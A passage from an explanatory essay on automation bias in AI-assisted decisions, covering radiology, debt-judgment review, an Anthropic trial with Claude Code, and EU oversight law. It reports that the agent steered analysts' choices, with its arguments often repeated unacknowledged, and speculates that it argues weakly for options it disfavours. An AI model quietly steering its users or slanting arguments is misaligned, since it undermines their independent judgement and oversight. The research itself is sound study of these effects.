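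Expertise doesn't reliably protect people from being swayed by a suggestion. The Transmitter, a neuroscience news site, describes a study of 50 professional mammography readers who worked with and without cancer-detection software. The six most skilled readers were worse at detecting difficult cancers with the software. In another study, researchers altered the listing prices that estate agents saw. The prices swayed agents with seven to nine years of experience as much as they swayed students, but most of the agents denied being influenced, while the students admitted it.

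### Physicians shown doubts and rival diagnoses

Written explanations can mislead clinicians too. In *Fool Me Once?* (2024), 85 healthcare practitioners read chest X-rays with help from an AI, and text explanations led them to rely on it too much. Combining the text with an image that highlighted the relevant areas reduced this over-reliance.

In *AI Transparency Paradox*, Khanna, Wang and colleagues paid 257 medical students to make 3,855 diagnostic decisions. Explanations raised accuracy by 4.3 percentage points when the AI's advice was right and lowered it by 4.6 points when it was wrong. The explanations seem to have made students more willing to accept any advice, but no better at recognising bad advice. At those rates, explanations still improve overall accuracy if the AI is right more than about 52% of the time, which any system worth using would be.

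*The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, an article from Columbia University's biomedical informatics department, reports that physicians deferred more to an AI when they saw its suggestion before making their own judgement. The effect was particularly strong when a language model's explanation came first.

Federico Cabitza and others at the University of Milano-Bicocca have designed aids that make physicians stop and think, an approach they call frictional AI. Cabitza, Campagner and colleagues tested one in orthopaedic radiology in *Let Me Think!* (2023). Physicians saw the AI's advice alongside two other cases in which it had given the same advice, once correctly and once wrongly. This did not significantly improve their diagnoses, although the more experienced physicians valued it highly. The two cases show that the advice can be wrong, but the physician still has to work out whether it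 is wrong this time.

The group's "judicial" protocol goes further and withholds the recommendation. The physician sees a persuasive case for each of two rival diagnoses and chooses between them, as a judge would. Cabitza, Famiglini and colleagues (2025), in *From Oracular to Judicial*, tried this with eight spine surgeons and eight radiologists, who looked for fractures in 18 difficult spinal X-rays. The participants first made their own diagnosis, then saw two activation maps, which highlight the areas of an image that count towards a diagnosis. One map supported a fracture and the other supported no fracture.

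Overall accuracy was no worse with the maps than without them. Experienced clinicians improved significantly (p = .045), while less experienced ones did not. Cabitza and colleagues suggest that the less experienced clinicians may have found comparing two explanations too demanding. Alternatively, only the experienced clinicians may have known enough to reject the wrong map, which would fit Jones and colleagues' finding.

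However, the evidence is thin. *How to Explain in XAI?* (Fregosi, 2025), by a member of the same group, reports a gain of 0.99 standard deviations for experienced clinicians, with a confidence interval from 0.50 to 1.47. An interval that far from zero would normally come with a p-value much smaller than .045. Everyone also looked at each X-ray twice, and no group took a second look without the maps, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the maps from the effect of looking again. It also had no group that saw a single recommendation, so it can't show whether the protocol reduces over-reliance.

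Fregosi describes a larger study that would fill some of these gaps. At least 50 clinicians and medical students would each judge ten written cases adapted from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. Five cases would come with a single recommendation and a persuasive explanation. The other five would come with two rival diagnoses, from a single system for one group and from two opposed systems for another. Comparing the groups would test whether people take an objection more seriously when it comes from a different source.

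Fregosi predicts that physicians will be more accurate with the single recommendation, because it is simpler to use, but will feel more responsible for their decisions with the rival diagnoses. Each participant would see only one wrong recommendation in five from the simulated AI, so the study would need many more participants, or more errors, to measure over-reliance well.

No published trial seems to have given clinicians a language model's written argument against its own diagnosis. Activation maps are a weak substitute because they show where to look but don't give a reason.

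### Debt cases split into separate requirements

A default judgment is a court's ruling in favour of the party that brought a case when the other side hasn't responded. In Los Angeles, defendants respond in only 6% of debt collection cases, so the court usually sees only the creditor's argument. Case files average 55 pages, and the court's attorneys spend about four minutes checking each one.

In *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments*, Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues (2026) audited 188 cases in which the court had granted a default judgment. They found that 4% had defects serious enough to rule out a judgment, 10% should have resulted in a smaller sum, and 32% had errors that the creditor should have corrected first.

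The researchers then built an assistant with OpenAI's GPT-4.1. They divided the legal test into seven requirements, and each requirement into smaller questions, such as whether the complaint gives the date of the last payment. For each question, GPT-4.1 picks out quotations and tables from the file, and software confirms that they appear there. GPT-4.1 then marks the question "Satisfied" or "Not Satisfied" and explains why, with links to the highlighted passages. A case that fails any question fails the whole requirement.

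Worledge and colleagues tested the assistant with 66 law students, who stood in for court staff. They had 80 minutes of training and up to ten minutes for each case. Students with the assistant judged about 94% of requirements correctly, compared with 88% for those without it, and took 26% less time.

| Type of defect | Defective cases caught, alone → assisted | Sound cases passed, alone → assisted |
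|---|---|---|
| Rules out a judgment (11 cases) | 73% → 82% | 82% → 91% |
| Calls for a smaller sum (18 cases) | 61% → 94% | 93% → 91% |
| Creditor could correct it (44 cases) | 86% → 89% | 69% → 82% |

In two of the three rows, reviewers caught more defective cases and also passed more sound ones, whereas more scepticism alone would have made them pass fewer sound ones. But there were few defective cases, and the improvement in the top row comes from a single extra case. The two conditions together also produced only 408 case reviews, about half of the 792 expected from 66 people reviewing 12 cases each, and the paper doesn't explain the difference.

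The assistant alone was right on about 93% of requirements, so students who copied all its answers would have done nearly as well as those who checked them. The students caught most of its mistakes, but they followed some wrong recommendations on questions that unassisted students got right.

The paper's accuracy figures allow a rough estimate of how well students distinguished correct recommendations from incorrect ones. The assistant made about 104 mistakes in 1,428 requirement decisions, and the students who used it made about 90. If they accepted fewer than half of its mistakes, at least 38 of their errors came from rejecting correct recommendations. That implies a d′ of at least 1.8, well above the values for two-sided rationales. But these questions were much easier to check than most in the other experiments, since students without help were right 88% of the time.

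The system could split a case into separate questions instead of writing a counter-case. For the mobility claim, it would ask whether the claimant can walk 50 metres, whether she can do it repeatedly, and whether she can do it safely. The 200-metre walk is evidence of distance only. To answer the other two, the system would have to quote the lines about the handrails and the hour of rest, or report that it had found no evidence. Either result would expose the gap in the case for refusal without anyone having to argue against it.

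This works best when a rule has clear parts and the reviewer can confirm each answer faster than they could find it alone. The largest gains came on requirements that involved searching many pages for a specific fact. A list of requirements also omits any objection that its designers didn't foresee. Worledge and colleagues did not test a counter-case or a version with the quotations but no verdicts, similar to the evidence-only condition Jain and colleagues used.

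The list itself may have helped as much as the assistant. Students without the assistant worked through the same list and caught 8 of the 11 cases with the most serious defects. The court had rejected none of a random sample of 92 requests, although six had defects of that kind. Court staff don't normally use such a list, and they have less than half the time per case that the students had. They also have far more practice, so the comparison is only suggestive. Worledge and colleagues plan a year-long study in the court.

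Professionals may also misunderstand an explanation that seems clear to its designers. In *If it didn't happen, why would I change my decision?* (2022), judges thought aloud about a risk score for defendants awaiting trial and explanations of how the score would differ if some fact about the defendant were different. The title sums up their response. A counter-case disputes what the actual facts show, so it may be closer to the arguments judges are used to.

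### Analysts facing two defensible options

Many professional decisions, unlike whether a debt claim is within the time limit, have more than one reasonable answer. In *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin studied such decisions at Anthropic. They had 50 practitioners of causal inference, the statistical study of cause and effect, work with the coding agent Claude Code for about an hour. The practitioners had to estimate how much an advisory programme had helped the members of a fictional farming cooperative, and then recommend expanding or ending the programme.

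*AI advice and expert judgment* (Turner, 2026) lists the choices analysts faced. For example, they could measure crop yield per hectare or yield per dollar of operating costs, and they could give every farm equal weight or weight farms by production. For each choice, a coin flip decided which option the agent would favour, but the participants did not know this. The agent had instructions to argue honestly for that option and to change its mind if the data clearly supported the other one.

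Participants chose the agent's side 86% of the time across the four analytical decisions, so the coin flip moved the share choosing a given option by 72 percentage points. Its direct effect on the final recommendation was smaller, at 17 points, and not statistically significant (p = .069). But the agent also seems to have influenced the recommendation through the earlier decisions, since its four preferences there were enough to predict 82% of recommendations, compared with 61% from always guessing the more common one.

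When participants later justified their choices, 77% repeated the agent's arguments, sometimes almost word for word, and only 15% mentioned the agent in any answer. More than half rated the recommendation as more their own than the agent's. The experiment can't show whether the agent persuaded them or they just went along with it.

The agent rarely explained why a competent analyst might choose the other option, according to KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026), a German article about the trial. In 39% of decisions, participants neither took a position nor asked about alternatives. Among those who had taken a position, 60% switched when the agent disagreed with them, and disagreement made switching 53 percentage points more likely than agreement did.

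Experience, education and trust in AI did not reliably change the agent's influence, according to IT之家's *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (2026), a Chinese news report. However, nearly a third of the participants had two years or less of analysis experience, and all of them were new to the subject of farming. Expertise seemed to matter more in Iqbal's *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work* (2026), a small study in which 20 professionals took a data-science hiring test with an AI agent. Those who delegated more finished more of the test but were more likely to produce invalid solutions. Experts more often broke the task into parts and examined what the agent produced. That test contained errors for them to find, whereas both options in Anthropic's trial were sound.

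Removing the agent would not help much. IT之家 reports that 55% of analyses done without AI had serious flaws in their methods or code, compared with 6% of those done with the agent. The median analysis also took 90 minutes without the agent and 65 with it.

Herdağdelen and colleagues suggest that agents could give the strongest case for each option, or ask for the user's view before giving their own, but they tested neither idea. Because neither option was wrong, d′, which measures how well people tell right from wrong, can't show whether a counter-case would help. A better test would be whether a counter-case reduces the 72-point effect of the agent's preference, which was set by a coin flip. If analysts were choosing for their own reasons, that random preference would make little difference.

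A counter-case can show the analyst that there is a choice to make, though not which option to pick. It could also include the result of choosing the other option. If the programme looks worthwhile per hectare but not per dollar of costs, the cooperative needs to know that more than it needs a long discussion of either measure. An agent can run both analyses quickly, and the analyst can check them.

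Treating the two sides equally would take some care. With no assigned preference, the agent chose the same five options in 91% of runs, so it has preferences of its own. If it argues less convincingly for options it would normally reject, as Carro and colleagues' debaters did, a two-sided rationale could still favour its usual choices. Many offices using the same model could then reach the same conclusion and mistake their agreement for independent support.

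### What European law requires

The EU's AI Act treats systems that assess eligibility for public benefits as high-risk, with some exceptions. Under Article 14, providers must design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand a system's limits and interpret, disregard or reverse its output. The design must also enable them to remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output.

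Awareness of automation bias is a modest standard, since a warning on the screen might achieve it without helping a reviewer find the handrails mentioned in the physiotherapist's note. Article 14 doesn't limit how many wrong recommendations reviewers may accept. An agency could include a case against the recommendation among its oversight measures, but Article 14 doesn't require one.

The Act originally set most duties for high-risk systems to begin on 2 August 2026. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed delaying them for uses such as benefit decisions, to December 2027 at the latest. An agency therefore has to check the amended timetable before assuming Article 14 already binds its provider.

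Since May 2018, Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has given people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects. There are exceptions for contracts, explicit consent and decisions authorised by law. If the decision is based on a contract or consent, the person can demand human intervention, give their view and contest the decision. If a law authorises the decision, as it might for benefits, that law must include suitable safeguards.

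Under guidelines that Europe's data protection authorities finalised in 2018, human involvement in a decision must be more than a token gesture. The reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision and must consider all the relevant data. In a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on it. By the same reasoning, a benefits office whose staff almost always approve the model's refusals might struggle to show that a person made the decisions.

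Like Article 14, Article 22 doesn't require opposing reasons. The Commission also proposed rewording Article 22 in November 2025, but the proposed wording doesn't require them either.

### A counter-case as a record

A counter-case could still help someone who contests a decision. A claimant who appeals normally receives the agency's reasons for refusal, which give only one side. If she also received the counter-case and it included the handrails, she could ask why the reviewer refused anyway. If it left them out, she could argue that the reviewer had probably missed them too.

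The record would be more useful if the reviewer had to answer each objection before deciding. Unlike "I considered both sides", a specific reply such as "She takes this painkiller every day" is something a tribunal can check against the claimant's prescriptions. Neither Article 14 nor Article 22 expressly entitles the claimant to see a counter-case, so an agency that wanted to allow this would probably have to write it into its own rules.

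The same record could also help the agency defend an approval that nobody examined. The agency might cite the counter-case in every file as proof that its staff weigh both sides, even though the model adds one automatically and reviewers may never open it. Written replies wouldn't fully solve this. The analysts in Anthropic's trial gave fluent reasons that often came from the agent, and a busy reviewer could likewise paste in a sentence from the rationale for refusal. As KIberblick notes, a signature on a recommendation then becomes weaker evidence of independent judgement.

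Disclosure may also give the agency a reason to want weak objections, because a strong one in the file helps a claimant who appeals, while a vague one makes the refusal look as if it had been tested. Suttle and Lillis found that the choice of advocate alone could change who won a legal case, so a tribunal would need to know which model wrote the objection and what instructions it had.

An office's records over a year might show whether reviewers take counter-cases seriously, which a single file can't. A tribunal or auditor could ask how often reviewers changed a decision after reading a counter-case, and whether they did so more often when the recommendation was wrong. Frequent changes aren't a good sign in themselves, because a reviewer who simply became more sceptical would make them too. The office would also need to recheck a random sample of refusals, since its mistakes go unrecorded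 when claimants don't appeal.
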